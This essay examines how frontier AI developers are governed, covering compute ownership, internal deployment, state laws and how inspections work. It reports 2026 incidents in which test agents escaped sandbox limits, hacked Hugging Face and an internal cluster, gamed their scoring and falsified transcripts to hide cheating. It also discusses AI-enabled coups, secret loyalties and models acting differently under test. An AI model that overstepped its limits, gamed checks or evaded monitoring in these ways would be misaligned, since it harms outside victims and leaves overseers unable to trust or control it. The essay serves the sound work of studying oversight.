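# Governing powerful AI: inspections, democratic oversight and private control

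## How the most capable AI is built, owned and used

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Statutes often define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. A single model can draft a contract, write software and look for security flaws in a computer network. The companies that train these models, known as frontier developers, largely decide for themselves how to build them, what to test, who may use them and when to withdraw them.

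In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chip maker Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump on AI regulation. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the accord is voluntary and relies on internal and external auditors. Several US states have passed laws, and members of Congress have circulated bills and discussion drafts but have not agreed on what a federal law should contain. Proposals for more public control include inspection, licensed auditing, liability, orders to stop a system, citizens' deliberation and changes of ownership. Whether any of them would work depends on how developers operate internally and where outsiders could intervene.

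### From computing power to release

Building a frontier model requires computing power, or "compute", from very large numbers of specialised chips running together in data centres. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled data on 500 such systems from 2019 to 2025. The performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months, while their hardware cost and power needs doubled every year. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and about $7 billion of hardware, and needed as much power as 250,000 households. A developer's management decides how much compute to seek, but investors and cloud companies have to agree. Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, by the time it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens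 at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

The chips then run a training program that feeds the model huge amounts of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. In a later phase, reinforcement learning, the program gives the model tasks and adjusts the numbers to favour whatever scored well. These numbers, called the model weights, are for practical purposes the model itself, because anyone who has them and enough computers can run it, copy it or train it further. Research staff choose the data, the tasks and the scoring, and management decides which training runs go ahead.

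During and after training, the developer runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Many developers have also written a safety framework, a set of their own rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and two internal bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Safety and Security Committee, review matters under it. OpenAI (2026) explained after an accident described below that its testers measure the upper limit of a model's hacking ability without the filters that block dangerous requests from customers. This matters for oversight because a version of the model with fewer restraints than any customer will meet may be running inside the company months before release.

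Staff may also start using the model for their own work, which is called internal deployment whether or not the company ever releases the model. Internal use has become very large at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the median researcher's daily use of AI coding tools would have cost $2,400 at the prices the company charges outsiders, and use at the 90th percentile would have cost $23,000. METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was using several unreleased models to help develop further models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable of these models estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That number comes from informal polls and interviews and deserves little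 weight. METR also estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI. The developer decides which employees get an internal model, what tools come with it, and how closely anyone monitors its use.

Release is the stage that outsiders see. A developer can keep the weights on computers it controls or rents and sell access, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. A developer that sells access can still retrain the model, tighten or loosen the filters, connect new tools, open restricted abilities to vetted customers, or shut the product down. OpenAI, for instance, gives selected security teams access to its models' hacking skills for defensive work. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of this control, because it can't recall the copies.

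On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise concerned decisions that were at the company's own discretion.

### Agents, and how long a task they can finish

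An AI agent is the same kind of model as a chatbot, but instead of answering a question and waiting, it uses tools to pursue a goal. It can run a program, read the result and choose the next step, continuing for hours if needed. Autonomous capability is the ability to carry out long, many-step tasks in this way without a person directing each step. This changes oversight because an agent may act before anyone checks its work, whereas a person can read a chatbot's bad answer and ignore it.

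The usual yardstick is the time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, most of them in software. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that human time, and reads off the point where the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours therefore succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert four hours. (The agent itself may need far less time, or more.)

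These numbers are easy to overinterpret. METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The paper found that tasks get only slightly harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, and then much harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a far smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

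OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the tasks in its own research work that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring a training run to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI both builds the agents and estimates their success, so an outside check would be useful. If the figures are accurate, the agents can often do half a day's skilled work alone, though they fail more often than they succeed.

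### Who owns the developers, and who owns the computers

Five American developers stand out for how much compute they have. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each was using at the end of 2025, in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The table lists these estimates with each developer's owners. Anthropic's founders hold about a tenth of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). SpaceX went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

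| Developer | Owner | Compute in use, December 2025, in thousands of H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private shareholders; not on a stock exchange as of November 2026 | 1,743 (1,251–2,185) |
| Google DeepMind | Google, part of the listed company Alphabet | 1,583 (1,008–2,549) |
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026; seven co-founders own about 10%, and Amazon and Google have large stakes | 1,190 (842–1,717) |
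| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta, a listed company | 996 (606–1,638) |
| SpaceXAI (xAI) | SpaceX, listed since June 2026 | 615 (551–700) |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that nobody can say with confidence which had more.

The five companies are less separate than they appear in the table. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the hardware they use and own very little. Google competes with Anthropic, rents computers to it, and held a stake in it worth more than $100 billion at the November share price. Amazon is also an Anthropic supplier and shareholder, on a similar scale. Anthropic also agreed to rent the whole of xAI's first Colossus data centre and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A company that supplies a rival's computers presumably has some influence over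 it, which a rule based only on who trains the model would not cover. Share ownership can also be a poor guide to control, since Anthropic's founders hold a bare majority of the votes with a tenth of the stock.

Governments and universities once owned much of the world's AI supercomputing hardware. In Pilz and colleagues' data, companies' share of total AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, and the public sector's share fell below 20%. The United States accounted for about three quarters of the total and China for 15%. The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's capacity, because many owners publish little. Pilz and colleagues think the overall distribution is still broadly representative, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

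According to a newer estimate by Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Use is less concentrated than ownership. The five developers in the table probably used less than half of the total at the end of 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic together at 15–20%. The rest went to smaller developers, systems that choose advertisements and posts, and models for biology or robotics, among other uses. Use may become more concentrated. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the world as a whole, which doubles their share in two and a half years.

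Governments therefore depend on the companies they supervise. A public body that wanted to train a comparable model, even just to understand the process, would probably have to rent the computers from one of them.

### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives OpenAI's account. OpenAI was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards and had meant to keep the agents off the internet. They gained internet access anyway, communicated with one another without permission, and searched other companies' computers for answers to their test. From about 10 July they worked their way into Hugging Face's systems, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Between 13 and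 19 July, agents also gained full administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI had an internal alert on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day and publicly disclosed its agents' involvement on 21 July. It reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. It quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed some training runs. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, separately investigated the agents' behaviour.

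The model that drove most of the attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. A law that applied only once a developer offered a model to the public would not have covered it. OpenAI first called it a "pre-release model", then said a week later that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. The August account added that an internal team had seen agents getting unauthorised internet access in late May. The managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of the agents' communications. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

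OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. It found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. The models stole data in one case and planted malicious software in another, and nobody noticed at the time. Meta disclosed its own incident soon afterwards. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), Freedman and Hadfield, who both support a bill that would license outside assessors, argue that the public knows of these failures only because the companies chose to reveal them. This slightly overstates the OpenAI case, since the victim had already reported the break-in, although OpenAI was the one to tell the public whose agents were responsible. The claim is stronger for Anthropic's three cases, because the company found them in its own records.

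### What an oversight system has to settle

Someone has to see what happens inside an AI developer, and at present the developer sets the terms. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research and was able to publish its main conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

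Inside OpenAI, the company's own committees judge what the evidence means, under rules the company wrote. Another question is who can stop a training run or shut down a model when the developer would rather continue. OpenAI itself decided on the July delays. Someone must also answer for harm to outsiders like Hugging Face, which had no part in the test that damaged it.

The last question is who decides what to build, how fast, and for whose benefit. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Inspectors could determine whether a company follows its own safety rules but still have no say over how fast it develops AI.

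## The objection to private control, and the replies

Critics of private control over frontier AI make at least four arguments, often without distinguishing them. Owners profit from risks that other people bear. The public never agreed to the power these companies have. Companies can gain power by using models that no outsider sees. A few people in command of obedient AI systems might one day be able to seize control of a country. These arguments depend on different facts and call for different remedies, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

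### Who profits and who bears the risk

The argument about risk is that a developer's owners should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable. Its two factual premises are that the owners collect the profits from a powerful model and that people outside the company bear part of the harm if something goes wrong. It also relies on the familiar economic idea that people take more risk when they can pass their losses on to others.

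A former Unesco official makes a similar argument in The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally*, and proposes pausing development of the most advanced models until lawmakers settle who is liable for harm. The article claims that no other industry lets companies judge for themselves whether their products are safe to release. This is overstated, because American carmakers certify their own vehicles, though the government writes the standards and can order a recall.

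The July break-in at Hugging Face supports the premise that outsiders bear some of the risk, though one incident with limited losses can't show how much of the total they bear. The premise about profit needs qualifying, because customers also gain whenever a model is worth more to them than it costs.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited these wider gains to argue for lighter regulation in an October 2026 interview with Politico. According to The Daily Beast's *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*, he said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for people having agency. He would turn down a guarantee of no major hacks, scams or misuse if it meant giving those up, because he expects people to do vastly more good than bad with the technology. He made an exception for catastrophic risks, such as a serious loss of control to AI.

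Altman also objected to the idea that AI is so dangerous that a single lab should hold it and share out the gains, calling this "a completely unacceptable trade-off" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). He presented this as an issue on which OpenAI and Anthropic differ, and an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company's proposed rules apply only to frontier models. Altman does support tougher rules in some areas and has backed the call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to slow the most advanced development, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI CEO says AI will cause some bad things*. He had raised concerns about overreach before, telling senators in May 2025 that "some policy is good" but that he had become more afraid of it going too far (Tech Brew, 2025).

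Altman's forecast is about totals. If he is right, that is a strong reason not to ban the technology, but the people who get hurt may not be the ones who benefit. His position also requires someone to decide which risks are tolerable and which are catastrophic. At OpenAI, its own committees now do much of that work. In *Of course the government should regulate AI*, a Los Angeles Times columnist similarly doubts that the heads of AI companies should be left to do this balancing.

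Regulation does harm when it delays something useful. If a model would help researchers find a treatment, every month of review is a month that patients wait. Late regulation also does harm. The same column gives the example of black lung disease, which doctors had identified by the middle of the nineteenth century, although coal dust did not come under federal oversight until 1969.

Some critics of the industry think the necessary law already exists. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, writes in an op-ed quoted by the Los Angeles Times that longstanding laws cover how AI companies develop and deploy their products. Her examples include product liability and tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. Zephyr Teachout of Fordham Law School adds that investigators shouldn't drop a matter because a company says it didn't intend the damage. Both want the authorities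 to enforce existing law now.

Existing law, however, normally compensates people after the harm, and a large enough disaster could cost more than any company can pay. It is also unclear how well its categories fit AI. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed a bill that would classify AI systems as products to make product-liability claims easier, which suggests that current law leaves the question open.

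The argument about risk therefore supports making companies pay for the harm they cause, with some outside limit on the risks they can take. It also supports inspection, because nobody can price or limit a risk without knowing roughly how large it is. It is a much weaker argument for changing who owns the companies, because a government that owned a developer would collect the profits and could also be tempted to run risks at other people's expense.

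### Power that nobody voted for

According to the argument from consent, AI companies make decisions that shape the lives of people who can neither refuse those decisions nor remove the people who make them. The argument's moral premise is that such power is legitimate only if the people subject to it have some say. It follows that the companies' power is illegitimate even if they use it well and compensate everyone they harm.

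Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist for Daily Maverick, quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, who says that six people are determining the future for eight billion without their consent. Sidley himself worries about influence over belief. He thinks that people will increasingly get their knowledge through AI systems, and that nobody will be able to trace how a model nudged someone towards an opinion. This claim is empirical, and Sidley offers little evidence of how strong the influence is.

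The evidence about who makes the rules is better. Altman said in a 2025 interview that philosophers and ethicists had informed ChatGPT's code of behaviour but that he and the board ultimately decided it, according to Fortune (2025). "The person you should hold accountable is me," he said. A user who disagrees with him can complain, sue or switch to another product, but can't vote him out. That is considerable power over a widely used product, but it falls far short of determining the future of eight billion people, so Harris's line is better read as a warning than as a literal description.

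The usual reply is that competition disperses the power. Altman once worried that AI would concentrate influence in a few corporations, but by the time of that interview he thought widespread adoption would counter this. Regulation could reduce competition, however. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) notes criticism that rules backed by OpenAI and Anthropic could make it harder for smaller companies to keep up. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by exempting small firms. Illinois, for example, requires outside audits only of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

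Competition lets people choose between chatbots but not choose slower AI development, and it gives no choice to people who don't use chatbots. The leading developers' financial ties to one another may also weaken the competition between them.

Another reply is that the companies have expertise the public lacks. Altman told Axios that Congress had probably failed to act because the technology moves fast and people struggle to regulate the right things without slowing innovation. Sidley concedes part of the problem. He lists underinformed voters among the objections to his view and admits he has no idea what question would go on a ballot paper. But while an engineer may be the best person to estimate the chance that an agent will break out of a test, whether that chance is worth taking depends on how much people value the benefits and fear the harm, and engineers have no special authority on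 that.

Inspection would do little to satisfy someone who finds the consent argument convincing, since a company could pass every inspection and still make all the important choices. Wider participation, whether through legislatures, elections or citizens' deliberation, addresses that concern more directly. If the US government took the American developers into public ownership, American voters would gain an indirect say, but most of Harris's eight billion would still have none.

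### What companies do with models they never release

Another argument is that outsiders can try a company's products but have much more trouble observing how it uses its models internally. A developer can become more powerful by using its best models for research, strategy or the analysis of user data, and outsiders learn about this only if the company, or someone inside it, tells them. Since nobody can check power they don't know about, legal duties should begin when a company starts relying on a model internally, even if it hasn't released the model.

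*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how far the law already does this. It compares the European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It finds three gaps, in scope, timing and information.

The scope problem comes from product regulation, where duties usually begin when a company puts something on the market. The federal bill defines "deploy" as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, but the bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a model that doesn't comply, which would not affect a model used only inside the company. California and New York do cover internal use. Their laws require large developers to explain how they assess its risks,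 including the risk of a model evading oversight, and to review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, though neither law defines "extensively".

Kwon and Casper read the EU AI Act as covering most internal use, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use and has only a narrow exemption for scientific research. Their reading relies heavily on Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). But Pistillo calls the matter an open question and sets out arguments on both sides, so the Act's coverage of internal use is less certain than their reading suggests.

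The timing gap arises because internal models can change every day. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then in February trains it on the company's own code and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be able to do far more. If the company classed each change as minor, it may not have had to disclose anything before its next quarterly summary. The EU code ties reassessment to material changes in what a model can do, but the developer also judges which changes are material.

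A regulator can demand documents about a model only if it knows the model exists, but it would need those documents to find out. An internal model doesn't generate the complaints, press coverage and scrutiny by rivals that a public product does. New York requires large developers to register, so officials there know which companies to watch, but they don't know which models those companies are running.

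Illinois has since passed its own law, SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The first four rows of the table are based on Kwon and Casper, and the Illinois entry is based on law firms' summaries.

| Law or bill | Does it reach internal use? | When the developer must reassess or report | What officials receive about internal models |
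|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (duties for general-purpose models since August 2025) | Probably, but the point is open | After a material change, as judged by the developer | A high-level safety framework; reports of serious incidents |
| California SB 53 (law, signed September 2025) | Yes, but "extensive" use is undefined | Quarterly risk summaries; yearly review of the framework | Confidential summaries; incident reports within 15 days |
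| New York RAISE Act (law, signed December 2025) | Yes, with the same undefined term; only for models with a link to New York | Quarterly risk summaries; yearly review of the framework | Confidential summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a register of developers |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (federal bill, introduced September 2025) | Duty to supply materials, but the ban applies only to outside release | Mainly before outside release | Code, data and weights, if officials know to ask |
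| Illinois SB 315 (law, signed July 2026) | Yes | Risk summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule; yearly outside audit | Summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a redacted audit report |

The Illinois audit narrows the information gap. Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify what companies told officials in California or New York. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, an outside auditor in Illinois will check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, report material deviations and describe the developer's internal controls. The developer keeps the full report and sends state officials a redacted copy, so the officials will still see less than the auditor. Auditing legal compliance is also different from testing what the internal models can do.

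The other two gaps seem largely unchanged. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definitions as closely tracking those of California and New York, so the uncertainty about "extensive" use has probably carried over. The regular internal-use reports are again summaries of the developer's own assessments, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), and a yearly audit is too infrequent to keep up with a model that changes weekly.

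Companies have some good reasons to resist fuller disclosure. Kwon and Casper accept that a leak could expose trade secrets and that a badly drawn rule could burden ordinary research. They reply that other industries have managed similar problems. The US nuclear regulator, for example, keeps inspectors on site, and drug companies submit detailed trial protocols before testing begins. They also suggest basing legal duties on how a company uses a model, such as whether staff rely on it for important work or run it with reduced safeguards. Regulators would struggle to verify that from outside. A limit based on how much computation the company uses to run the model would be easier to check, but it might not track risk very well.

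Competition, the standard answer to concentrated power, may make this problem worse. Kwon and Casper argue that it pushes companies to deploy strong models quickly and to underinvest in protecting them from theft.

Kwon and Casper analyse legal texts, so their paper is good evidence that outsiders can't see much, but not that companies gain a great deal of power from what they hide. The best evidence so far for the second claim is METR's rough estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress. The evidence that unreleased models can be dangerous is firmer, since one of them was responsible for most of the July break-in.

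Inspection is the natural remedy for hidden use of AI, because voters can't instruct a company about a model they have never heard of. Changing the model's owner might not help, since the new owner could be just as secretive, and a government laboratory might even classify the information.

### Seizing power with an AI workforce

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a state. A coup today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, and can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking could do much of their work. If a few people commanded those systems and nobody else had anything comparable, mass refusal would no longer offer much protection. The conclusion is that no small group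 should have unchecked command of such systems.

The danger could arise in several ways. The head of an organisation could openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model, so that it appears to serve an army or a ministry but works for someone else. If that model helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. A small group might also keep the strongest capabilities to itself and use them to plan and act faster than anyone could respond.

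The premise about AI replacing human cooperation is still a forecast. By OpenAI's own estimate, its agents fail more often than they succeed at half a day's research work, and running a ministry is far harder. But their success rate rose quickly during 2026, so their current weakness is a poor guide to what they will be able to do in a few years.

The July agents did things their developer had not wanted, so a plotter might also be unable to rely on AI systems to obey. That shouldn't reassure anyone else, because leaders who had replaced their human staff with AI would have few people left to check whether the systems were still following orders, and a coup attempt could end with the systems themselves in control.

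The best argument for fearing the state more than the companies is that a government already has soldiers and police, so moving the models from a company to the state could give the same people everything they need for a takeover. Davidson and colleagues name heads of state and military officials, alongside the leaders of AI projects, as the people most likely to attempt a coup using AI. Even a legal power to halt AI systems could be used against political opponents.

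Altman's objection to a single lab is also strongest on this point. If several companies have comparable models, no one has an AI workforce that others can't match. That protection would disappear if one developer pulled far ahead, and outsiders might not notice if it did so by deploying its models internally.

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against AI systems helping with coups, technical checks for secret loyalties, and access to the strongest capabilities shared among several independent parties. These combine inspection with a division of control, whereas replacing one owner with another, public or private, would leave a small group in charge.

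### Two proposals from one senator-elect

The choice of remedy is already a practical question in Congress. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected Democratic senator, has called for an agency like the Food and Drug Administration to evaluate frontier models before release. The Business Times reports that he has also voiced support for a 50% public stake in the largest AI companies. Such an agency could discover that a model is dangerous and perhaps keep it off the market. But it would have no say over what the company builds next, and if it evaluated models only at release, it would miss any that the company kept for internal use.

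The stake would give the public half of the profits that shareholders receive. Whether it also gave the public control would depend on the shares' voting rights, which need not match the size of the stake. Even a public majority on the board would need technical staff with access to a model's weights to detect a secret loyalty in them.

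## What an inspection of an AI developer examines

Someone has to examine a developer from the inside to find out whether its model hides a secret loyalty or whether the company follows its own safety framework. Strictly speaking, an inspection is an examination that the developer may not refuse, carried out by or for a public authority. The best-documented examinations of frontier developers so far have been voluntary, and the company invited the examiners. The practical steps are much the same for both kinds, so these voluntary examinations give a fair idea of what an inspector could learn and what obstacles they would face.

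### One examination, step by step

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

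Before the examination began, OpenAI set the period it would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, what instructions they had, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The questions left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would help. The scope also excluded agents' earlier use of unauthorised message boards in training and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. A written scope shows readers what an examination covered, but whoever sets it can exclude the hardest questions without withholding any documents.

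Inspectors usually examine documents next, including the safety framework, test results and risk assessments. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, points out that such documents describe the intended design, which may differ from what happens in operation. A reviewer can spot a conclusion that goes beyond its evidence or a threat nobody considered, but can't tell from the documents that someone has switched off a filter.

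METR and Redwood therefore relied mainly on records left by the agents' activity. They had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. At first OpenAI gave them only about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it supplied a second set of 1,196, which partly overlapped the first. It chose these with a simple search for any agent that had used the board.

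To check that this larger set was complete, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity and the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. A check like this is useful even if the company is honest, because a well-meant selection can still leave out something important.

Like financial auditors, AI inspectors have to consider whether managers have falsified records, but they also have to consider whether the AI has. In this case, agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts while experimenting with ways to hide their cheating. By 19 July agents also had administrator control of a cluster running the software that held the message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until the following day. METR thinks it unlikely that agents altered the board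 in any important way but can't rule it out.

The investigators couldn't run the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't use it either. They also couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to ask for data. An examiner with direct access can find files that nobody thought to hand over and check that a safeguard is running, but can't recover events that no system recorded.

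Examiners can also run tests of their own. Repeating the developer's tests may expose mistakes in how it ran them, but it won't correct flaws in their design, such as using a biology quiz that doesn't measure the ability to make a weapon. New tests avoid that problem, but the result still depends on how much effort the tester puts into drawing out the model's abilities. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites simulated network attacks run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Raising the computing budget tenfold improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. In another example, METR's estimate of one model's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once reviewers discounted the tasks on which it had cheated. A success that holds up under such a review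 shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might still succeed with a larger budget or a different set-up.

In the OpenAI case, the investigators mostly analysed text, and there was far more of it than three people could read. They gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, even though about 5% of the agents in the attack had been copies of it. Redwood Research reports that these AI analysts made errors that people missed for some time and often took the side of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators couldn't rule out that the analysts had lied to them, but they judged the job completely infeasible in the time available without AI help. A public inspectorate would face the same choice.

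They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Interviews can reveal how someone put a dataset together and which other records exist. Several researchers said the models had been improvising message boards since at least May, which the July transcripts alone wouldn't have shown. An examiner still has to check what people say, and some people won't say much. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders.

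About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that couldn't be solved as intended, so they looked for a way to fool the program that would score them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked and, to a much lesser extent, to steal answers. They had worked out the answers within hours but didn't submit them because they expected a check on how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check. The evidence for this sequence of events is good, but it doesn't explain how training produced agents willing to behave this way.

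Before publication, OpenAI could comment on the report and remove any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI's comments also led to changes of emphasis and tone. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the text noted it. METR also admitted weighing the risk that the report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. Letting a developer correct factual errors improves a report, but if the developer can also delete material, readers have to take the examiner's word for what is missing.

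In the last step, a re-check, the examiner returns to see whether the fixes worked. METR and Redwood didn't do one because OpenAI's remedies were out of scope. The events of early July show why a re-check matters. On 5 July OpenAI began a security investigation after agents overloaded an internal software library. It dealt with the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, replaced the library with a clean copy on 6 July and approved new experiments on 7 July. By the next day, agents were exchanging messages through the new copy. A trial run aimed at that specific problem might have caught it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a full investigation as METR envisages it would also trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the planned remedies address the cause. Such an investigation could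 take weeks or months.

### Degrees of access

How much an examiner can establish depends largely on what the developer gives access to. The table lists six levels of access, roughly from shallowest to deepest.

| Access | What the examiner can do | What may still stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send requests and read the answers, as a customer would | Abilities behind the filters; the reasons for an answer |
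| Models without safeguards | Test a version with filters off, or one trained to answer every request | How the model behaves with its normal protections |
| Reasoning records | Read the text the model writes while working on a task | Anything that influences the model but doesn't appear in that text |
| Model internals | Measure activity inside the model, alter it, or train the model further | How the company uses the model |
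| Company logs | See what agents did in real work and what the monitoring software caught | Events that nobody logged, or that agents erased |
| Staff placed inside the firm | Follow training and decisions as they happen, and question employees | Whatever employees can't see or won't discuss |

A company may grant one kind of access without the others. An outside specialist might study a model's internals for months without learning which employees can switch off the system that monitors it. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that by default it gives testers access to models that are intended for the public or ready for release. It also gives some testers reasoning records or versions without safeguards when it considers that necessary.

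Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so good test results alone are weak evidence that a model is safe, and repeating the same kind of test adds little. An examiner also needs evidence from the model's ordinary use, reasoning records and internal workings, as well as some assurance that the company's monitoring would contain a model that misbehaved despite good test results.

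Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) that safety training can stop a model from expressing a harmful aim without removing the aim. It therefore wants outside evaluators to get, at a minimum, raw reasoning records, versions of the model with reduced safeguards, the ability to train the model further, and measurements of its internal activity. Some developers can also adjust a model's internals so that it treats a test as real use, and Apollo wants outsiders to have the same tool. In general, it says outsiders should get access equivalent to whatever the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

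Apollo has a stake in this, since it does such testing itself. But parity is a sensible rule, because outsiders with weaker tools than the company's own staff would struggle to challenge the staff's conclusions. Its weakness is that it depends on what the developer's own staff do, so a developer that never studies its models' internals would not have to let outsiders study them.

### How many tests are enough

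Even if models behaved the same in tests as elsewhere, a few tests would reveal little about rare failures. AISI unintentionally provided an example between 25 and 28 July 2026. Its *Incident Report* explains that AISI was testing models' hacking skills with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. AISI made 122 runs on two challenges, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer. In 10 of those runs (8.2%), agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

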